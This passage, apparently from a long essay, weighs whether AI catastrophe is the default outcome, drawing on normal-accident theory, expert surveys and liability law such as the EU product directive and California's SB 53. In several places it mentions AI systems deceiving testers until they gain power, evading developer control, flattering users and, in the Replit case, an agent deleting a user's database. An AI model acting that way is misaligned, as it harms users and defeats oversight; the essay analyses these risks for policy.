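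A reader can find all five premises plausible without accepting the conclusion. If a reader gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability of catastrophe is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). At 80 per cent each it is about 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent each about 8 per cent. Two people could therefore think every premise more likely true than false and still disagree about whether disaster is the default. Yudkowsky has fairly criticised this kind of calculation because people tend to set the probability of each step too low and forget other routes to the same result, but his criticism does not establish what the probabilities should be.

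Some reviewers were harsher than Kraus. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, calls the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and accuses it of hiding its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reposts, with a commentator's objections, an essay in which the company Mechanize wrote that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. The complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable has some force, because if a safe system and a patient, hostile one would both behave well in tests, hardly any test result could count against it. That makes the theory hard to check but doesn't make it false, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this difficulty is exactly the problem.

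### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI has a default outcome. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects that depended on how people and institutions used them. In their view, developers and the companies that use AI can prevent most accidents with familiar engineering methods. The market will often give them a reason to, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and regulators can deal with the rest.

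They do not count misalignment as an accident. They define it as a case where the system works as its developers designed it or as its users commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what those people meant. They doubt such a system would get far. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones.

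This is a good answer to the worry that an AI will take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the worry that a system will behave well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect lies, and that defences such as better cybersecurity would work against a hostile AI as well as human attackers. Whether this is enough depends on how well good behaviour in low-stakes work predicts behaviour when the stakes are high, a point that MIRI and Kraus dispute.

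Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, although it was either going to hit or miss, and later measurements settled the question. The strangelet risk is speculative in the same sense, as was the 1 per cent chance of ignition in Castle Bravissimo.

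AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid supports that objection, since astronomers responded to a speculative risk by measuring it urgently. Discounting the 2 per cent because the real figure might be zero would have been strange, when it might also have been 100. But calling a risk speculative is still useful as a reason to look for evidence that would change the estimate.

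In November 2026 the two returned to the subject with a third researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which places views of AI on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habit. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics appear in the same corner, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. The three researchers themselves hold that AI is transformative and that the bottlenecks are strong.

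They now take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but say their first results suggest it cannot yet do so when the work is open-ended. They had leading AI agents produce research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". They also want societies to become more resilient to harm that developers have not prevented.

Bottlenecks are a better argument against rapid benefits than against rapid harm. A new drug has to pass clinical trials before it reaches patients, however quickly an AI designs it, but an AI could attack a power grid without anyone's approval. The damage also depends on the resilience of what is hit. The same AI failure would do less damage in a country that can run its hospitals without the internet for a month than in one that can't, so the destructiveness people attribute to a technology is partly the fragility of its surroundings.

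### Accidents built into the design

The second form of the criterion comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if their operators are competent and their parts are well made. Such systems have two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately see. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else.

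Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and his main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because water flows one way and engineers know what happens if the wall breaks. A university is complex because its departments affect each other in odd ways, but it is loosely coupled, so a timetable problem can wait a few days.

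On 28 March 1979, a problem during routine maintenance at Three Mile Island stopped the pumps supplying the water that carried heat away from one of the reactors. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves closed on their pipes, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room went out, which operators took to mean that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back its emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anybody shut off the leak, and about half of the core melted.

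None of these faults would have been very serious alone. Perrow thought the operators could not reasonably have understood the combination while it was happening, and had no time to work it out. He called this a "normal" accident because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it is frequent. Backups don't necessarily help, since every extra valve and alarm is another part that can interact with the rest.

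Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged this pessimism in the 1980s. They studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. A carrier launches and lands jets at short intervals on a crowded deck, with fuel and explosives nearby and a young crew that changes constantly. The Berkeley group found that sailors trained continually, that several people watched each critical step, and that in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most. Even a very junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Planes had to land elsewhere while the crew searched, but the sailor received a commendation for reporting the loss.

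In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which he had expected to fit the more optimistic one. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was apparently a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring rang the wrong bell. Pilots there ran to nuclear-armed aircraft, believing war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In this case the safety system itself created the danger, as Perrow would have expected.

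But Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He later wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl were not normal accidents, because the people in charge had not tried very hard to prevent them. People also have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so they may be tempted to find plenty of both after an accident. The Berkeley findings have a similar weakness, since an organisation counts as highly reliable only until it has a disaster. Together, Perrow's theory and the Berkeley findings suggest that design makes some accidents more likely and that good organisation can greatly reduce their number, but they don't show that it can eliminate them.

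### Normal accidents with AI

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that AI systems are especially prone to this kind of failure and that regulators should plan for it. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy similarly argued that AI systems were already complex enough to fit Perrow's theory, and that coupling would tighten as more algorithms interacted directly. Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy drew on both Perrow and the Berkeley group in a 2021 practical guide that focuses on the properties of the whole system rather than a single root cause.

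Automated trading had already provided an example on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped to stop the fall. The pause loosened the coupling between the programs, which gave buyers time to return, but it did not make the programs easier to understand.

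The AI failures of 2025 only partly fit Perrow's theory. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was complex in his sense, because several changes combined to cause the problem, but it was coupled loosely enough for the company to withdraw it. The Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database was simple but tightly coupled, because no safeguard blocked it.

These differences lie mostly outside the AI model. The same model is loosely coupled when a person reads its answers and decides what to do, and tightly coupled when it can move money or shut down machinery by itself. Many of the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend loosen the coupling, such as circuit breakers, reversible actions, and limits on what a system can access. They also recommend redundancy, but Perrow would have been more doubtful about that.

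A normal accident also need not be large. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor but released little radiation, and studies have not established that it killed anyone. Perrow therefore considered a system's potential for catastrophe separately from its tendency to have accidents, and wanted to abandon nuclear power because he thought it was high in both. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI when they imagine a single agent that controls almost every consumer device. If it misbehaved, people everywhere might lose their data at once, but they see the concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident. An AI system can thus be certain to have accidents without tending to devastate civilization.

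### One technology, two levels of care

A dangerous strangelet would do the same damage whether the experimenters were careless or careful, because physical law determines what happens. Their care could affect only whether they ran the experiment.

AI developers also face facts they cannot change, such as how often a given training method produces dangerous goals. But they can choose a different method, train the system on different data, or give it less access to the world. Nuclear reactors are closer to AI in this respect, because how engineers design a reactor affects how dangerous it is, even though the physics is the same everywhere. The reactor at Chernobyl could become more reactive when its cooling water boiled, whereas in most Western designs boiling slows the reaction.

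For AI, then, destructiveness is a conditional probability:

P(catastrophe | method, care).

This is the probability of catastrophe given how developers build the system and how much care they take. The table shows how much it can vary for a single technology. All the numbers are invented, and each is conditional on the step above it having happened.

| | Rushed release | Careful release |
|---|---|---|
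| Training gives the system a dangerous goal | 90% | 90% |
| Testers fail to notice | 90% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail to contain the system | 90% | 30% |
| **Catastrophe** | **73%** | **8%** |

Both columns describe the same training method and the same tendency to go wrong, but disaster is the default outcome in the first column and unlikely in the second. Whether the technology is destructive "by default" therefore depends on which column describes the industry's ordinary level of care at the time. If every developer rushed in 2027 and regulators had made the careful release normal by 2040, an identical system would meet the criterion in 2027 but not in 2040.

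Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the figure in the careful column is far too low. They think no testing or safeguards that developers could arrange soon would reduce the danger much, so only a different method, which nobody yet has, would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect low figures in both columns, because they think a system with serious faults would fail at simpler jobs first. The two pairs disagree about how dangerous AI is and about how quickly the danger falls as people take more care. If it hardly falls, AI closely resembles a strangelet in this respect for as long as developers keep the current method.

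MIRI's forecast of more than 90 per cent applies if governments do not intervene. The institute's leaders do not think extinction is inevitable, and they call for an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects worldwide. They can still consistently call disaster the default, just as doctors can say that an untreated infection is fatal by default even when they have a cure.

### What AI researchers expect

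No accident record can supply real numbers for the table, so people often turn to surveys of experts. In the latest, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result is a poor guide to probability, because a researcher might want this whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 60 per cent or at 2 per cent.

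In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One version of the survey's question on extinction risk asked what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions in all, three with a median of 5 per cent and one with a median of 10 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome of this kind.

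The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The median is the middle researcher's estimate. Someone who had no idea which researcher to believe would weight them all equally and use the mean.

An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machines with high-level intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those categories include outcomes far short of extinction, so the difference between this figure and the 5 per cent does not show that opinion has changed.

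The choice of respondents matters too. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the talks began, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. AI researchers are a less obviously biased group, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

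*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared estimates of this risk from 241 language models and found a median of 10 per cent, with nine tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

Narayanan and Kapoor think all such numbers lack a proper basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody has a comparable set of past AI catastrophes or an exact model of how one would happen. The surveys are still good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that most do not regard catastrophe as the default. A default outcome should at least be more likely than not, and the median researcher put the chance at one in twenty.

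The survey does not directly refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose prediction applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. The researchers gave an overall probability, which already allows for the chance that developers will be careful, that governments will step in or that nobody will build it. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 per cent chance that somebody will build superintelligence with current methods and thinks this would go wrong half the time. If nothing else could cause the catastrophe, the researcher's answer would be 5 per cent, even though the risk from building the system is 50 per cent. Testing their claim would require asking researchers what they expect from a specified method and level of care.

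A risk can also be far too high without being the default. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely. The median researcher's 5 per cent estimate covers both extinction and disempowerment. If it were all extinction, expected deaths in today's population would be about 415 million. By comparison, Adrian Kent thought no government would have approved a particle collider certain to kill 120 people.

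The tolerable level of risk depends on the expected benefits, as it did for the planner in Bostrom's 2026 model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It also notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews while their companies continue to build more powerful AI. None of those risks is high enough to make disaster the default outcome, but all are at least twice the survey's median.

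## What does each way of sorting change in law and prevention?

Courts and legislators have to decide who pays for an AI accident while researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Existing rules draw on intent, ignorance and destructiveness, but each rule can leave victims of a serious AI accident without full compensation.

Intent matters mainly for punishment. Criminal courts distinguish a developer who wanted a catastrophe from one who was merely careless. American civil courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but only for malicious or reckless conduct, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Sorting by intent does not settle who should bear the cost when nobody wanted the harm, which is the usual situation after an accident.

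### What should a careful developer have foreseen?

Most accident claims in American and English law rest on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Reasonable care means guarding against dangers that a sensible person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a company can't avoid liability by showing that none of its staff thought of an obvious hazard. But it isn't liable in negligence for harm from a danger that no reasonable company would have recognised.

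In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Somebody who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. A developer should spend $1 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, because the expected loss is $10 million. If nobody could have known about the danger, a reasonable developer would have treated *P* as practically zero, and no precaution would have looked worthwhile, however large *L* turned out to be.

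Foreseeability can depend on who is arguing the case. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding and caught fire. The wharf's owners sued, but the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases, ruled that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. Five years later the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won before the same court, because their evidence showed that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk and could have stopped the leak without expense. It had been awkward for the wharf's owners to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because that would have meant their own welders should have stopped work too.

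Courts usually require only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not its size or exact mechanism. The planners of Castle Bravo expected fallout, so they could hardly have called radiation injuries unforeseeable just because there was more fallout than they had calculated. With AI, the result may depend on how broadly a judge describes the harm. In 2024, a developer could foresee that a model might give dangerous advice, but probably not that training it to write insecure code would make it hostile to humanity.

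Even a foreseeable danger may not be enough to prove negligence. Weil points out that the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, not building the system doesn't count as one. If an AI system remained dangerous after its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, nobody would have been negligent.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

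Victims in Europe will soon have an alternative under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product, but free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December.

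Ignorance matters again under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect.

The word "objective" means that a company's own ignorance is no excuse. In a 1997 case about the same defence in the older directive, the European Court of Justice added that the relevant knowledge must have been accessible. One of the court's advisers, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. It would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about that paper. It would be more reasonable to expect an AI company to know about an English preprint on language models.

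Software makers keep this defence but lose another, which normally lets manufacturers escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It doesn't apply if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer is also in control for as long as it can send out updates, and Article 11(1)(e) refers to the state of knowledge during that period as well as on the day of release. If a researcher discovered the defect a year after release, a company that still controlled the model would probably lose the Article 11(1)(e) defence for later injuries.

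Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence, and may deny it for further categories of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that most draft national laws retain it. Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. The German exception would cover an altered bacterium like the one that killed wheat in Oregon. None of the three has singled out AI, but Finland's exclusion would include it.

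Many governments are late in writing the directive into national law. By about September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

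The directive also leaves out several kinds of harm. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes, so Jason Lemkin could not have claimed under it for his company's deleted database. It also doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses on a customer's behalf, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so people might have no claim if a system got out of control during a test in another part of the world.

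The EU withdrew its proposal for separate rules on AI liability. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the question of who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

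### Dynamite, tigers and advanced AI

The destructiveness criterion resembles an existing rule in American law, strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil explains the rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* with two examples. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if the rubble hits a passer-by, and the owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand, even if both took reasonable precautions. An abnormally dangerous activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that remains even when everybody takes reasonable care.

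This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's. Most blasting hurts nobody, so injury is not the default outcome, but the remaining risk is high enough that the blaster should pay for any harm. The risk must also be foreseeable. If physicists had good reason to think a collider harmless, running it would probably not count as abnormally dangerous, even if it then produced a strangelet. Strict liability under this rule would therefore not cover the purest Type-0 case.

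Weil wants American courts to treat the training and release of AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm they cause. State legislatures could also impose strict liability directly. He argues that a developer that risks other people's lives but doesn't pay for the harm will take too many risks, just as a factory that pollutes for free will pollute too much. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to spend more on safety and move more slowly.

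His proposal deals with ignorance better than negligence law does. The particular failure would not have to be foreseeable, only the general danger that nobody can fully predict or control the system. But a judge would first have to accept that this general danger is highly significant, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably dispute for most AI. A judge might also doubt that the activity is uncommon, since vast numbers of people use AI, although only a few companies train the most advanced models.

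Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object that liability can do only a limited amount to govern advanced AI and should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A regulator can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt. But it has to know which precautions to demand, whereas a company facing strict liability has a reason to look for precautions the regulator doesn't know about.

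Strict liability could also discourage useful systems. An AI doctor that saved a thousand patients and killed ten might bankrupt its maker, because the families of the dead could sue while the company could charge the survivors only a modest fee. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting strict liability to certain systems or harms, but it would then have to decide in advance which were dangerous.

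### One failure under three rules

Suppose that in 2027 a company trains an AI health assistant further on ordinary pharmacy records and then releases it. For reasons no expert predicted, the extra training causes the model to recommend a deadly combination of common medicines to people who describe their symptoms in a certain way. The usual tests miss it, and 10,000 people die before doctors notice the pattern. Full compensation, at $5 million per death, would be $50 billion, but the company has $8 billion in assets and insurance.

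In a negligence case, the families would argue that the company should have foreseen that a health assistant might give dangerous advice. The company would answer that it ran every test a careful developer would have run. The families would probably lose unless they could name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the deaths.

Under the European directive, claimants would not have to show that the company was careless. They could easily argue that a health assistant should not recommend deadly combinations of medicines. To use the development risk defence, the company would have to prove that nobody could have *discovered* the defect, not just that nobody predicted it. Engineers can't always explain why a model behaves as it does, but they can test it with thousands of wordings of the same question. The defence should fail if such testing would have exposed the fault, and succeed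 if no known method would have, except in countries such as Finland, which don't allow it.

Under Weil's version of strict liability, the company would owe compensation whatever tests it had run. The families would only need to show that the deaths resulted from the unpredictability that made the activity abnormally dangerous. The table applies each rule to all 10,000 deaths.

| Rule | The company pays | Others bear |
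|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the company took reasonable care | Nothing | $50 billion |
| EU directive, if the defence succeeds | Nothing | $50 billion |
| EU directive, if the defence fails or does not exist | $8 billion | $42 billion |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | $8 billion | $42 billion |

The "others" are mainly the families, along with their own insurers and any public support they receive. Even when they win, they get only 16 cents for each dollar they lost.

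### When nobody can afford the damage

This shortfall grows with the size of the disaster. At the same $5 million per death, damages for Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would be $6,000 trillion, about fifty times annual world economic output. Insurers could not cover it either. A company with $8 billion stands to lose $8 billion whether it causes $50 billion of harm or destroys civilization, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

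He therefore wants courts to charge companies for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident occurs. Suppose a type of AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident through the same weakness. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company would pay an extra $1 billion on average, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

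Existing law does not allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case.

The method also requires small accidents to be much more common than catastrophes. If the small accident in the example had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the extra damages would have to be $10 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. In the comments on his summary, Weil accepted that his framework would not work very well if decision-makers expected small accidents to be rare. He also accepted that companies might learn to eliminate small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. To avoid this, he would give most weight to small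 accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

His plan also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a requirement that coverage increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to take the risk before going ahead, which should help if the developer's managers were too optimistic. But an insurer could not sensibly price a hazard it had never heard of, and in a Type-0 case it would probably share the developer's mistake and sell the policy cheaply.

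The European directive allows governments to set up schemes to compensate victims when the manufacturer is insolvent, preferably without using public money. An industry fund could have paid many of the families in the health assistant case. Such a fund could not compensate people for the loss of civilization, and it would encourage caution only if riskier companies had to pay more into it.

### Which catastrophes does California's law cover?

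California's SB 53 aims to prevent disasters through planning and disclosure, and it doesn't set up a scheme to compensate victims. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. Large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", which means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

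- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore limits catastrophic risk to foreseeable risks. How much this excludes depends on how broadly regulators and courts read "foreseeable". "The model might evade control" is foreseeable in general terms, so a plan should cover it even if nobody can say how it would happen. A plan does not have to include a hazard that nobody could foresee under any description, though it would be hard to require a company to write about something it could not know.

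The three types of incident may exclude more cases than the word "foreseeable" does. The deaths from the health assistant would be two hundred times the threshold, but they might not fit any of the three types. The model gave bad advice to people who asked for it. It did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and few people would call its mistake murder. An AI that designed a useful organism with a disastrous property, as in Google DeepMind's example of mirror life, might fall outside the list for the same reason.

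The reporting rules are broader in that they also cover failures nobody could have foreseen. A developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. Officials could therefore learn about a surprising failure after it happened, if it was small enough for them to respond.

### Preventing unseen risks and foreseen accidents

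The best way to prevent a disaster depends a good deal on what people know about it. For unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular horizon scanning, a systematic search for hazards that nobody has yet identified. They also want institutions to follow general norms of good risk management if their work could plausibly be dangerous. Warnings must then reach the people who make decisions, which did not happen at Aberfan.

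Foreseen accidents allow further measures, which require some idea of how the accident would happen. Engineers can build failsafes, set up safe operating routines, or choose a less accident-prone technology. Lawmakers can make effective precautions compulsory. Insurance can also make a company pay for the accidents it expects to cause, which works best when the insurer can estimate how often they will happen.

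AI developers need both failsafes and horizon scanning. Replit could have protected Lemkin's database with a failsafe, because people already knew that a careless agent might delete a database. But nobody could have designed a failsafe for emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it. They did so through the kind of open-ended experiment that horizon scanning for AI would have to include.

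Horizon scanning can never show that the list of hazards is complete. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend also spending on two other layers of defence: response, which stops a disaster from growing, and resilience, which helps humanity survive one that grows. These can work even against a hazard nobody predicted. If the company in the example had given its health assistant to only 1 per cent of its users until doctors noticed the pattern, about 100 people would have died instead of 10,000. But a gradual release would not help against a system that could do global damage from a single computer.

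### Caution that others do not share

One careful developer may not be enough. Bostrom writes that extra caution by the pivotal actor could help against a Type-0 vulnerability, but only if an "onrush of incautious actors" does not follow with the same technology. Suppose that ten laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding against it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

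1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

In this example, a single laboratory can cause a catastrophe by misjudging the danger, even if none of them is racing or has bad intentions. Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

A cautious laboratory can do more good by discovering the hazard and convincing other laboratories than by only stopping its own work. In a true Type-0 case the others would want to listen, since they are going ahead only because they think the work is safe. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 stopped their own work and also published their reasons, so other scientists could check them. A laboratory that waited a few years and found nothing would only have given somebody else time to go first.

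Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading information that helps people cause harm. An assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result.

### Does ignorance pay?

Companies have a reason not to look for hazards if they are liable only for the ones they know about. Suppose a $5 million study would detect a fault that has a 2 per cent chance of existing and would cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the study is worth doing if the fault would be cheap to fix. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay that $20 million, so it would have good reason to run the study. If a court would excuse it for not knowing, it could save $5 million by skipping the study.

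Negligence law partly prevents this, because a company has to make the enquiries a reasonable company would make. But a study that goes beyond ordinary practice can leave its managers worse off legally. If the study finds a danger and the managers release the product anyway, the report becomes evidence of recklessness, which could expose the company to punitive damages. A competitor that never commissioned such a study might look merely unlucky. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly point out that blame encourages people to avoid creating risks but also to conceal them.

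The European defence gives a single company less reason to stay ignorant, because anyone else's published discovery of the defect can defeat it. But an entire industry could still benefit if nobody looked for defects. This worry is more serious for AI than for most products, since outsiders often can't examine a company's most advanced models or its training data. The companies that would benefit from the defence therefore partly control how much scientists know about the defects.

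Once a case reaches court, a European judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has a plausible claim. If the company doesn't comply, the judge must presume that the product was defective. These rules help when a company hides a study, but not when it never carried one out. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. But its definition of catastrophic risk still ties their main duties to foreseeable dangers, so a company that discovers a new danger creates extra work for itself.

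Legislators could abolish the development risk defence for advanced AI, as Finland has done for products generally, or allow it only to developers that had searched with the best available methods, given independent researchers access and published what they found. Under the second rule, a developer would gain nothing by avoiding the search, but it would still not have to compensate the victims of a fault that everybody had honestly missed.
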